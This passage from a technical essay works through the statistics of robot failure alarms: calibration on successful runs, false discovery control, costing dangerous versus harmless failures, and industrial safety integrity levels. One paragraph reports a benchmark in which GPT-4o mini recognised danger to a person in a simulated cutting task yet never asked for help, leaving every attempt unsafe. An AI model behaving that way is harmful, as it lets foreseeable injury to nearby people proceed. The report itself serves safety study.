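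Römer and colleagues tested the agreement rule on robots. Their detector, FIPER, scores how unfamiliar the camera images are and how widely the policy's possible next movements scatter. It raises an alarm only when both scores, each summed over a short window, exceed their thresholds at the same time. They compared this with raising an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, using three ways of setting the thresholds. The detection and false-alarm rates below are their averages over five tasks, and the last column is the precision calculated from those averages using the precision formula.

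| Threshold | Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | Both | 59% | 13% | 4.4% |
| Constant | Either | 93% | 57% | 1.6% |
| Band around a typical curve | Both | 72% | 16% | 4.3% |
| Band around a typical curve | Either | 98% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Separate for each moment | Both | 91% | 35% | 2.6% |
| Separate for each moment | Either | 100% | 95% | 1.1% |

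Requiring both scores more than doubled precision in every case, but with the constant threshold it also raised the miss rate from 7% to 41%. Even the best precision is far below the fleet's 15% because the false-alarm rates are so high. The altered objects in the tests explain part of this. Römer and colleagues also trained the image score on the same successful runs they used for calibration, and they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs. When a network scores runs it was trained on, the scores are too low, which tends to make the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues suggest the "either" rule for settings where a failure could hurt people or damage expensive things.

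Waiting for the two scores to agree also delays alarms. FIPER raised its alarms on failed runs after 30% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 18% for the image score alone and 25% for the movement score alone.

A simpler form of agreement is to require one score to stay high for several steps. When Römer and colleagues used the score at a single moment instead of a window of several steps, most successful runs set off an alarm, and detection was only slightly earlier. Adding up the score over the entire run also worked less well than the window. It detected failures late, mainly because failed runs last longer.

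### A second check on the alarms

The second detector needs to check only the runs that the first one flags. Cazares extends her cargo example with a more expensive scanner that examines only the 590 items the first scanner flagged. It confirms 88 of the 90 real threats among them and clears 475 of the 500 harmless items. Precision rises from 15% to 78%, while the detection rate falls from 90% to 88%.

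Her figures are invented, and she assumes the second scanner works as well on items that fooled the first as on ordinary ones. The human reviewers in the intrusion experiment did much worse. At their rates, reviewing the fleet's alarms would raise precision from 15% to about 35% but dismiss 13 real alarms. Still, only 585 of the fleet's 10,000 runs a month would need the second check, so it can be slow or expensive if the robot can safely pause during it.

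### Controlling the false discovery rate

All the methods so far require an estimate of the failure rate to predict precision. Statisticians have a procedure that limits the share of false alarms in a batch of runs without one. It starts by giving each run a conformal p-value, the rank of its score among the calibration scores, expressed as a fraction:

p = (1 + number of calibration peaks at least as high as the new run's) / (n + 1)

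With 99 calibration successes, a run whose peak is higher than all of theirs has p = 0.01, and a run whose peak is lower than exactly five of theirs has p = 0.06. A small p means the run would be unusual for a success. The ordinary alarm sounds when p is at most α.

Bates and colleagues feed these p-values into the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised in a batch, counted as zero when there are none. For a batch of m runs it has four steps:

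1. Choose the highest acceptable false discovery rate, written q here (a different quantity from the response rate q in the previous section).
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest with qk/m.
4. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and flag the k runs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a batch has ten runs, q is 20%, and the smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and the other six runs all exceed their limits. The largest k that passes is 3, so the procedure flags three runs, including the one at 0.05 that exceeded its own limit. The procedure allows this because, if all ten runs were successes, about 0.6 of them on average would have a p-value of 0.06 or less, which is 20% of the three flagged runs.

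The calibration still uses only successful runs, and nobody has to supply b or β. If failures become rarer, fewer runs have very small p-values, so the procedure automatically becomes stricter.

The p-values in a batch are correlated, for the same reason that a month's false alarms are. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under this kind of correlation. Some other methods fail, such as Fisher's test, which pools the p-values to test whether a batch contains any failures. It should give a false positive 5% of the time, but it gives one 20.5% of the time when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set.

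### How much calibration data this takes

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1). To flag R runs out of m, the procedure needs p-values no larger than qR/m, so

n ≥ m/(qR) − 1

Flagging a single run among 1,000 at q = 10% takes at least 9,999 successful calibration runs. If ten runs in the batch stand out, 999 calibration runs are enough.

With fewer calibration successes than the minimum, the procedure raises no alarms. With 19 successes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. In a month of 10,000 runs at q = 10%, at least 5,000 runs would need that p-value before the procedure could flag any. Only about 585 would have it, so the procedure would miss all 100 failures.

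Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, derive nearly the same rule in a different way. They compare it with an ideal procedure that is given the exact distribution of scores from successes. The two perform about equally well once n reaches roughly m/(qk), where k is the number of failures the ideal procedure can detect. They developed the theory partly for finding faint galaxies, where they had about 3.3 million calibration values for a similar number of tests. In their simulations with many failures, as few as five or ten calibration values were enough.

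Controlling the false discovery rate requires about as many successful runs as a fixed threshold does. If the fleet flags 100 runs a month and 90 are real failures, the formula requires 999 successful runs, close to the 989 needed for 90% precision in the first table.

The requirement can grow when conditions change. One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration runs that most resemble the new conditions. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) shows that strong weighting can make even the smallest possible p-value high, because only a few runs then carry much weight. Strong weighting can therefore severely reduce detection when calibration data are scarce.

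### What the guarantee means when failures are rare

A false discovery rate of 10% does not always mean that 90% of alarms are real. In a batch with no failures, every alarm is false, so the share of alarms that are false is 100% if any alarm sounds and zero otherwise. Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% then ensures only that such a batch has at most a 10% chance of raising any alarm.

In a batch of one run, the procedure reduces to the ordinary alarm. The fleet's alarm sounds falsely on 495 of 10,000 one-run batches, so its false discovery rate by this definition is just under 5%, even though its precision is 15%.

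Batches of ten are not much better. The fleet's month would contain 1,000 such batches, about 904 of them without a failure. With 99 calibration successes and q = 10%, Mary and Roquain's result implies that about 90 of the 904 would raise a false alarm on average. Even if the procedure caught all 100 failures in the other batches, precision could not exceed about 53%. The false discovery rate approximates the share of an operator's alarms that are false only when most batches contain several failures, which for this fleet requires batches of several hundred runs or more.

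Like the false-alarm guarantee, this one holds only on average over calibration sets. Suppose the fleet's threshold is the highest of 999 calibration peaks, which gives an average of about ten false alarms a month. The fleet still has about a one in ten chance of getting 24 or more false alarms in a month. If it also gets 90 real alarms, at least 21% of its alarms would then be false, compared with 10% in the average case.

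Bates and colleagues offer a correction that makes the p-values valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 successful calibration runs, it raises the smallest p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. Flagging a single run out of 1,000 at q = 10% would then require about 46,000 successful calibration runs instead of 9,999.

An operator who sees too few alarms at q = 5% may want to switch to 10%, but choosing q after looking at the results invalidates the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) instead gives an upper limit on the actual share of false alarms at every possible threshold. All the limits hold at once with, say, 90% confidence, so the operator can inspect the whole list before choosing a threshold.

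The ranks of successful runs behave like the ranks of random numbers, whichever score is used, so their method simulates many batches of n calibration runs and m new successes and records how many false alarms each threshold produces. In their experiments, the resulting limits were considerably tighter than earlier ones, but none of those experiments involved robots. The method requires new successes to be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

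### Why batches do not suit a live stop

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values in a batch before it can flag any run. If the fleet processes its runs once a day, a morning failure may go unflagged until evening. That delay is acceptable for finding badly packed boxes before they leave the warehouse, or for selecting runs to retrain the policy, but not for stopping a moving arm.

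Online procedures decide on each run as it arrives. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that the threshold for each new p-value may depend only on earlier decisions. Many of these procedures treat q as a budget that each run reduces slightly and each alarm partly restores.

Long stretches without failures make this approach difficult. If an operator spreads a budget of 10% evenly over 1,000 runs, each run gets a p-value limit of 0.0001, which again requires 9,999 calibration successes. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) controls false discoveries in a data stream by processing it in short sections, and reports that both false discoveries and misses are very sensitive to the size of the calibration set.

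Dependence is a further problem because many online guarantees assume independent p-values. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) notes that standard guarantees do not generally extend to p-values from successive points in a series. For whole runs, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a partial solution, showing that the p-values are independent if each new run joins the calibration set after its own test and every run is a success. Once failures occur, someone has to keep them out of the set, which requires knowing how each run ended.

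### Ranking runs for a fixed amount of review

An operator with time to review 50 runs a month does not need to choose α or q. Sorting the month's runs by peak score and reviewing the top 50 is enough. With the bell curves used earlier, the fleet would get these results:

| Runs reviewed | Failures found | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 50 | 42 | 83% |
| Top 200 | 75 | 38% |
| Top 585 | 90 | 15% |

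Reviewing 50 of the 585 alarms at random would find about eight failures, while reviewing the 50 with the highest scores would find 42, provided that higher scores mean a higher chance of failure. Failures with low scores stay near the bottom of the ranked list.

Within one task, the operator can rank runs by their raw scores. Scores from different tasks may not be comparable, so the operator can instead rank by p-value, using a separate calibration set for each task. These sets have to be fairly large. With 19 calibration successes, every run above the threshold has the same p-value, 0.05, so those runs cannot be ranked by p-value.

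A fixed review budget keeps the workload steady but does not adjust to the number of failures. If a worn gripper caused 300 failures in a month, supervisors who reviewed 50 runs would miss at least 250 of them. In a month without failures, they would still review 50 good runs.

Ranking runs after the month ends is too late to stop any of them. To raise alarms during runs, the operator can set the threshold at the previous month's 50th-highest peak, which should give about 50 alarms a month if conditions stay the same. This needs no labels, because it counts every run, whether or not it succeeded.

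### Watching the phases where failures happen

If failures cluster in one part of a task, restricting the alarm to that part can raise precision. Suppose 80 of the fleet's 100 failures occur while the robot is placing an object, placement takes a fifth of each run, and false alarms are spread evenly over time. An alarm active only during placement would catch 72 failures and raise 99 false alarms. Precision would rise to 42%, but the alarm would miss 28 failures.

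Raising the threshold alone could do equally well. With the bell curves, a 1% false-alarm rate over the whole run gives 99 false alarms and about 73 real ones. Restricting the alarm to one phase is worthwhile only if failures are more concentrated than in this example. If the same 80 failures fell within a tenth of the run, precision would be 59%, with the same 28 failures missed.

After restricting the alarm to the placement phase, the operator should keep the old threshold or recalibrate at a lower α. Recalibrating at 5% on peaks from that phase alone would lower the threshold until about 5% of good runs set off the alarm again. The alarm would then catch more placement failures, but false alarms would return to about 495.

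The changing thresholds described earlier follow the usual scores of successful runs, not the timing of failures, so they do not serve this purpose. *FailureSpot* went through recordings by hand, frame by frame, and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, for instance by missing its target or getting stuck. This requires recorded failures. An operator without any has to judge from the task which phases are risky, and may turn the alarm off in a phase where an unexpected kind of failure occurs.

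## Costing frequent harmless failures and rare dangerous ones separately

Raising the fleet's precision to 50% with a stricter threshold would mean missing about 32 failures a month instead of 10. If each missed failure loses five minutes, the change is worthwhile, because the 22 extra misses lose 110 minutes and supervisors avoid 427 false alarms of a minute each. But it is a very bad change if one of those 22 failures is an arm striking a person. The calculation therefore needs separate rates and losses for harmless failures, which only take time or a retry, and dangerous ones, which can injure someone or cause serious damage.

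### Three costs instead of two

Let the subscript 1 stand for harmless failures and 2 for dangerous ones, so that b₁ + b₂ = b. Over N runs, the expected cost of an alarm's mistakes is

cost = N × [(1 − b)αC + b₁β₁G₁ + b₂β₂G₂]

The three terms are the costs of false alarms, missed harmless failures and missed dangerous failures. C is still the cost of one false alarm, and each G is the amount that acting on a real alarm for that kind of failure would have saved.

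Suppose 98 of the fleet's 100 monthly failures are harmless and two are dangerous. Each harmless failure loses 5 minutes, and each dangerous one loses the equivalent of 5,000 minutes, about 83 hours. A false alarm loses 1 minute. Without any alarm, the total loss from failures is 490 + 10,000 = 10,490 minutes a month. The table compares two detectors with the same false-alarm rate, using long-run monthly averages.

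| | Catches 90% of both kinds | Catches 90% of harmless failures, no dangerous ones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection rate | 90% | 88.2% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Cost of false alarms | 495 min | 495 min |
| Cost of missed harmless failures | 49 min | 49 min |
| Cost of missed dangerous failures | 1,000 min | 10,000 min |
| Total | 1,544 min | 10,544 min |
| Compared with no alarm | 8,946 min saved | 54 min lost |

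The second detector misses only 1.8 more failures a month, but those extra misses add 9,000 minutes of lost time. It is slightly worse than having no alarm, because its false alarms take more time than its catches save.

The usual test scores would hardly distinguish the fleet's two detectors. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) rates failure detectors by AUROC and by F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number. Neither score depends on what a failure costs, and the two detectors' F1 scores are 0.263 and 0.258. F1 can also be high for an alarm that nobody could use. In one *SAFECAST* test on a real arm, declaring every run a failure scored 0.73, while the actual detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.58.

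### How much the prices matter

The 5,000 minutes is an invented figure. The next table varies it and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Cost of one dangerous failure | Detector that catches 90% of both kinds | Detector that catches no dangerous failures |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 45 lost | 54 lost |
| 50 minutes | 36 saved | 54 lost |
| 500 minutes | 846 saved | 54 lost |
| 5,000 minutes | 8,946 saved | 54 lost |
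| 50,000 minutes | 89,946 saved | 54 lost |

The first detector is worth using if a dangerous failure is equivalent to more than 30 minutes of lost time, so an operator who believes the 90% catch rate can justify switching it on without an exact figure. At 5,000 minutes per dangerous failure, it would be worth using even if it caught only one dangerous failure in 185. The second detector loses 54 minutes a month whatever figure is used. If each false alarm takes 5 minutes instead of 1, and a dangerous failure still counts as 5,000, the first detector saves 6,966 minutes a month and the second loses 2,034.

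The number of minutes assigned to each mistake has more influence on the threshold. With the bell curves from the previous section, and the same scores for both kinds of failure, the false-alarm rate that loses the least time is about 0.65% when only harmless failures are counted. Adding the two dangerous failures raises it to about 7.5%. An operator who kept the lower rate would lose about 3,500 minutes a month to the alarm's mistakes instead of 1,460.

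The rate of dangerous failures is also uncertain. Two in one month are compatible with a true average of 0.2 to 7 a month, so the loss from them without an alarm could be between about 1,200 and 36,000 minutes. An operator also can't assume that dangerous failures will stay at 2% of all failures when the policy changes. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran several policies through 66 simulated tasks with built-in hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects, and found that weaker policies failed more dangerously than stronger ones.

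The number of dangerous failures also depends on how often the robot encounters hazards. *SafeManip* (2026) finds that collisions are the most frequent safety violation in simulated kitchens, but they no longer rank first when each kind of violation is divided by the number of opportunities for it. A fleet that moves from an empty cell to a busy corridor may have many more dangerous failures with the same policy.

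### Alarms that come too late

These savings assume that every alarm on a dangerous failure comes in time to prevent the harm and that supervisors answer it. If only half of those alarms came in time, the first detector would save 4,446 minutes a month instead of 8,946. If they all came in time but supervisors answered only 15.4% of all alarms, as in the earlier illustration, it would save about 1,380 minutes.

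There is little evidence on how much time an alarm leaves for a response. On the stove task in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the human operator stopped the robot. That could be enough time for an automatic stop, but not for a supervisor who takes 21 seconds to review an alarm, as the analysts in the intrusion experiment did. It is also unclear how long after the operator's stop any harm would have occurred. Agia says his monitor detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them.

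Recognising a danger also does not help unless the robot responds suitably. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), language models planned the actions of a simulated robot. In one cutting task, GPT-4o mini correctly identified the danger to a person in all 100 attempts, but it never asked for help, although it had that option, and every attempt ended in an unsafe state.

If the alarm may come too late, the operator can try to make the failure less harmful. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that carries hot water farther from people in case it drops the bottle. They define the impact of a failure as the probability of a harmful contact multiplied by its severity, and add this to the movement cost when comparing paths.

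They tested four paths for a simulated arm carrying an object over a table, assigning a severity of 10 to some objects below and 2 to others. They simulated each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop in each run. The path with the lowest predicted impact, 0.24, also had the lowest observed impact, 0.27. But the path with the lowest total cost had a predicted impact of 0.43 and an observed impact of 5.6. Using the observed impacts, another path would have had the lowest total cost. These figures are rough because each path had only about 15 drops, but they show that a sensible severity scale does not help much if the probability of harm is wrong.

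### Adding harm to the break-even rate

*RESCUE* applied the break-even formula for stopping and resetting a robot to failures that only ran out of time, and the formula has no term for damage. Accounting for damage adds H to the formula in two places, where H is the average harm done by a failure that runs its course, measured in resets.

It adds to the saving from a real alarm:

G = cost per step × (time limit − alarm step) + H

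It also adds to the cost of a false alarm. A wrongly stopped task has to be done again, and the new attempt may itself fail and do harm. On average there are b/(1 − b) failed attempts for every completed task, so the cost of completing a task without intervening rises by H × b/(1 − b). With the *RESCUE* inputs for OpenVLA-OFT, the break-even rate becomes

α* = 0.1398 × (0.0897 + H) / (1.2414 + 0.1590H)

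The first number is the odds of failure multiplied by the detection rate, 0.1590 × 0.879. If the alarm sounds too late to prevent harm, H no longer appears in the top line but stays in the bottom one.

| Average harm per failure, H | Break-even rate if alarms prevent the harm | Break-even rate if they come too late |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 resets | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.6 resets | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% | 0.9% |
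| 10 resets | 49.8% | 0.4% |

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms would have broken even if the average failure did as much harm as about 0.6 resets. If a reset takes ten minutes, that is six minutes of lost time per failure. If only one failure in 50 did any harm, that failure would have to do as much harm as five hours of lost time.

The break-even rate never exceeds the detection rate of 87.9%, however large H is. At that rate, the alarm would be no better than one that sounded at random.

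The fleet's figures correspond to the last row. Two in 100 failures are dangerous and lose 5,000 minutes each, which averages 100 minutes per failure, or ten resets of ten minutes. With the fleet's 1% failure rate and 90% detection rate, and the alarm times from *RESCUE*, the break-even false-alarm rate rises from 0.08% to 7.9%. Stopping and resetting at a 5% false-alarm rate then saves more time than it loses, if the alarm catches dangerous failures as often as harmless ones.

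### Training a detector on severity

A detector can learn to prioritise serious failures if it has examples of them. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, simulated 2,000 journeys by a wheeled robot through an arena with eight obstacles. The detector used one second of sensor data to predict whether a failure would occur in the next five seconds. Ferzana set a penalty of 1 for straying more than 3 metres from the direct line, 5 for passing within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, and 25 for a collision. Ferzana gave failures with higher penalties more weight in training, and in a further version also raised the weight when the robot was moving fast, close to an obstacle or receiving unreliable sensor readings.

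The table gives results for logistic regression, the simplest type of model. The original simulation produced no collisions, so all the serious failures are near-misses.

| Training | Serious failures caught | False-alarm rate per one-second window | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All failures weighted alike | 85.1% | 14.3% | 1,940 |
| Weighted by severity | 98.5% | 33.3% | 313 |
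| Weighted by severity and conditions | 99.8% | 49.9% | 82 |

Much of the improvement comes from sounding the alarm more often. When Ferzana set the two weighted versions to the same false-alarm rate of about 33%, they caught 98.4% and 98.6% of serious failures. Weighting by severity also lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.943 to 0.934. XGBoost, a stronger model, caught 99.8% of serious failures without any weighting, so weighting could have raised that figure by at most 0.2 percentage points.

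Whether the extra catches were worth it again depends on the base rate. Ferzana discarded about eight-ninths of the normal windows before testing. With those windows restored, the first weighted version would raise about 51,000 extra false alarms and avoid about 8,100 units of cost. It is worth using only if each false alarm costs less than 0.16 units, about a thirtieth of the cost of a near-miss. Moving from the first weighted version to the second is worth it only if each false alarm costs less than about 0.03 units.

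To test collisions, Ferzana weakened the robot's obstacle avoidance and ran 600 more journeys, 108 of which ended in contact. Weighting by severity raised the share of collision windows caught from 85.0% to 96.6%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 23.5% to 41.3%. The version that also accounted for conditions caught 98.4%, but it raised an alarm on 79.9% of normal windows. Ferzana considers that many false alarms defensible only where collisions are catastrophic.

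This training needs failures labelled by severity, which an operator with only successful runs doesn't have. The operator could still train a detector this way in simulation and set its threshold using the fleet's successful runs, but that would not confirm that it recognises the fleet's dangerous failures.

### Guarantees weighted by severity

Given labelled failures, conformal methods can also limit the loss from missed failures. The usual methods limit how often an error occurs, and conformal risk control extends them to limit the average loss. *CHOIR* (2026) applies it to road-crash records to bound the loss from overlooked injuries, weighting severe injuries more heavily.

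For the fleet, a natural target would be 1,000 minutes a month lost to missed failures, or 0.1 minutes per run. The method adds a safety margin equal to the largest possible loss divided by n + 1. If the largest loss is 5,000 minutes, the margin alone exceeds 0.1 minutes unless the operator has at least 49,999 runs labelled by outcome and severity. The fleet takes five months to complete that many runs, and a threshold that missed any of the failures in them would need more.

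Setting a separate threshold for each kind of failure is also difficult when examples are scarce. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which studies defects in manufactured goods, notes that separate thresholds become uninformative when some kinds of defect are rare. It instead limits the average risk across groups of defects, with more weight on severe ones. The miss rate in one rare group can still be high when the average is within the limit.

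### The "either" rule and separate alarms

An operator without failure data can still make the alarm more sensitive. Where people are at risk, Römer and colleagues suggest the "either" rule, which sounds the alarm as soon as one of their two scores exceeds its threshold. With a constant threshold, this rule caught more failures than the "both" rule but raised over four times as many false alarms. Its alarms also came earlier, on average at 20% of the maximum run length instead of 45%.

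With the fleet's figures for lost time, and the same detection rate for both kinds of failure, the "either" rule loses about 6,380 minutes a month and the "both" rule about 5,590. The "either" rule loses less only if a dangerous failure counts as more than about 6,200 lost minutes. Giving the "both" rule a separate threshold for each moment lowers its total to about 4,410 minutes, because that version caught almost as many failures as the "either" rule with far fewer false alarms. These totals leave out the benefit of an earlier alarm, which could change which rule is best if harm follows within seconds.

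A single sensitive alarm also interrupts work for failures that hardly matter. The operator could instead use a strict alarm for harmless failures and a sensitive one for dangerous failures. Suppose the sensitive alarm has a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 90% of dangerous failures. It would raise 495 false alarms a month and 1.8 correct ones, a precision of 0.36%. Acting on it would still be worthwhile, because the break-even precision is 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%. But few supervisors would keep responding to an alarm that is wrong more than 99% of the time, so it should stop the robot automatically, while the strict alarm could go to a person.

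Agia's full system already has separate detectors, one for erratic movement and one for a robot that makes no progress. These categories describe how a failure looks, and either kind can be dangerous. He adds that the two categories may not cover every failure.

Physical measurements are a better basis for an alarm about danger. The simulated monitors of Lyu and colleagues calculate a safety margin, such as the allowed force minus the measured contact force, or the distance to a hot surface minus the minimum safe distance. They warn when the margin is small and record a violation when it is negative. The limits come from outside the data, so setting them requires no failures, and successful runs show how often the alarm would interrupt good work. A real robot has to estimate some of these quantities, such as the distance to a person, and may get them wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI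 for Human Interaction* (2026) cautions that guarantees based on force limits depend on the underlying models of contact and injury.

### Harm in runs that succeed

The three-part sum leaves out any harm a robot does while completing its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs for excessive contact force, tilted containers, disturbed objects and similar problems. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but they broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs included at least one violation.

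Many of these violations are minor. One rule forbids moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres, and the simulated scenes contained no people. But success-only calibration counts every successful run as good, even if it broke a safety rule. If 20% of successful runs were unsafe, an alarm that sounds on 5% of successful runs could flag at most a quarter of the unsafe ones, even if it never sounded on a safe run.

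The operator can check the calibration runs for safety as well as success and remove the unsafe ones. The guarantee then limits alarms only on safe successes. The sum also needs a fourth term for harmful successes, with their own rate, miss rate and price.

### The objection to pricing an injury

Nobody can show that an injury is worth 5,000 minutes of robot time. Combining injuries and robot time into one total also hides that the operator gains the time while someone else may get hurt.

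Some methods assess how serious failures are without putting a price on them. *GuardianBench* (2026) has people rate the likelihood and severity of an accident from 1 to 5, where a severity of 4 includes severe injury and 5 includes life-threatening injury. These ratings rank accidents but don't show how many minor ones are as bad as one severe one, so they can't be used to decide how many false alarms to accept. Fan and colleagues measure how far a run exceeds a physical limit. If the limit is 200 newtons, their measure distinguishes a contact of 201 newtons from one of 500. They warn that equal scores under different rules do not mean equal harm.

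Choosing a fixed false-alarm rate implies how large a loss a dangerous failure is assumed to be, even if no one states it. With the bell curves and equal detection of both kinds of failure, a 5% rate minimizes the total loss only if a dangerous failure counts as a loss of about 2,700 minutes.

The operator could instead set a limit on harm, such as one missed dangerous failure a year, and choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. With two dangerous failures a month, the alarm could miss only about 4% of them. Under the same assumptions, this takes a false-alarm rate of nearly 12%, or about 1,150 false alarms a month. Compared with the 5% threshold, the operator would spend about 5,400 extra minutes for each dangerous miss avoided. People may find a limit of one miss a year easier to discuss than how many minutes avoiding a miss is worth, and they can still work out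 the number of minutes the limit implies before agreeing to it.

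## Judging when the unknown miss rate matters most for safety

An operator who sets a limit of one missed dangerous failure a year still has to know how many the alarm misses. How badly a wrong guess matters depends on everything else that stands between the robot and an injury. Engineers who design protective systems have a short equation for this. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces it from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC):

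hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the protection has to act. In the fleet, a demand occurs whenever a robot begins to fail dangerously, which happens twice a month, or 24 times a year. If the monitor is the only protection and every alarm prevents the harm, the probability of failure on demand is β₂, the miss rate for dangerous failures. Harm then occurs 2.4 times a year if β₂ is 10% and 24 times a year if it is 100%.

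Neither factor includes the false-alarm rate. An operator could cut α from 5% to 0.5% with a valid guarantee, and the harm would stay the same, or increase if the stricter threshold missed more failures.

If a person has to respond to the alarm, the second factor also depends on how reliably they do so. At the 63% effective detection rate in the earlier example, harm would occur about nine times a year.

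The IEC text adds that the equation holds only if the protection is sufficiently independent of the equipment it protects. Many learned monitors are not independent enough, because they use the policy's camera or internal signals. Glare that makes the policy reach for the wrong place may also make the monitor's score useless. A miss rate measured without glare would then underestimate how often the monitor misses failures caused by glare.

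### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, two makers of industrial electronics, publish the limits for each level. In these standards, a "dangerous failure" is a failure of the protection, not of the robot.

| Level | Highest failure rate per demand | Highest rate of dangerous failure |
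|---|---:|---:|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 hours |

The SIL limits per demand apply only to protection that has to act at most once a year. The fleet has 24 demands a year, or 2.4 per robot if there are ten robots, so the hourly limits apply. A monitor that missed slightly under 10% of dangerous failures would meet the per-demand limit for SIL 1, but it can't qualify on that basis here.

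With three-minute runs, the fleet works 500 robot-hours a month and has a dangerous failure every 250 hours. If the monitor misses 10% of these failures, one goes undetected every 2,500 hours, a rate 40 times the SIL 1 limit. To meet that limit, β₂ would have to be below 0.25%. This conversion is rough, because the hourly limits mainly describe equipment that works until a component breaks, while a learned monitor can miss a failure even when all its components are working.

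The standard for industrial robots is stricter still. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from an automation company, one way a robot can meet the new edition's minimum is SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours. By the same rough conversion, the fleet's monitor could miss at most one in 9,000 dangerous failures. IBF Solutions lists SIL 2, or an equivalent grade called performance level d, as the default for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a safety device detects danger. The scope of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical, service and consumer machines, so the standard does not cover surgical or household robots.

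It is unsettled whether a learned monitor may count towards these levels. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and takes no position on it at SIL 1. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning, does not cover safety systems that use AI, such as safety sensors.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The testing company Nemko notes that it offers guidance but sets no mandatory requirements. Part 3 of the planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft in April 2026. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use.

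Unless a safety assessor agrees otherwise, an operator should therefore not count the monitor towards the required level. A conventional device, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm when someone comes close, has to meet that level without the monitor.

### Why silence misleads

Almost every run without an alarm is free of dangerous failures, even if the detector is poor. If the fleet's detector catches 90% of dangerous failures, 99.998% of runs without an alarm contain none. If it catches none of them, the figure is 99.98%. Over a month of about 9,400 runs without an alarm, the number with a dangerous failure differs by fewer than two, which supervisors will not notice.

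An absence of injuries is weak evidence too, because a dangerous failure often happens when nobody is in the way. Suppose one in ten dangerous failures would injure someone if nothing stopped it. The chance of a month without injuries is then 82% with a detector that catches no dangerous failures and 98% with one that catches 90% of them. A month without injuries is therefore only 1.2 times as likely with the better detector.

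A full year without injuries would favour it by almost nine to one, but only if dangerous failures kept occurring twice a month. If they had become rarer, the record could be just as clean with a useless detector. A clean record puts an upper limit on the product of the two factors in the hazard equation, but we can't use it to estimate either factor alone.

Safety depends on that product while conditions stay the same, but measuring it takes a long time. By the 3/n rule, showing that harm occurs less than once in 100,000 hours requires about 300,000 hours without harm, which would take the fleet 50 years.

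### How quickly each miss rate becomes known

If someone records how every run ended, the fleet's 98 harmless failures a month are soon enough to estimate how often the alarm misses harmless failures. If it catches 88 of them in the first month, that miss rate is probably between 6% and 18%. The fleet has only two dangerous failures that month, so even if the alarm catches both, the miss rate for dangerous failures, β₂, could still be as high as 78%.

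To show with 95% confidence that β₂ is at most 10%, a detector must catch 29 dangerous failures without missing any, and this fleet would take over a year to have that many. A detector with a true miss rate of 10% would almost certainly fail this test, but one that missed only 2% would also fail it 44% of the time.

A high miss rate can show up sooner. A detector with a 10% miss rate has only a 1% chance of missing two dangerous failures in a row, so two straight misses in the first month would be good reason to stop trusting it. But someone has to notice the misses, and an accident log won't include a swinging arm that hits nobody. Recording contact forces and distances to people would help find these near misses.

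An operator may mistakenly apply the miss rate for harmless failures to dangerous ones, and combined figures do little to expose the error. Of the two detectors compared earlier, the one that caught no dangerous failures had an overall miss rate of 11.8%, compared with 10% for the other. Telling those two rates apart would take roughly 2,000 failures, or nearly two years. If dangerous failures were logged separately, the operator could usually tell the detectors apart within two months.

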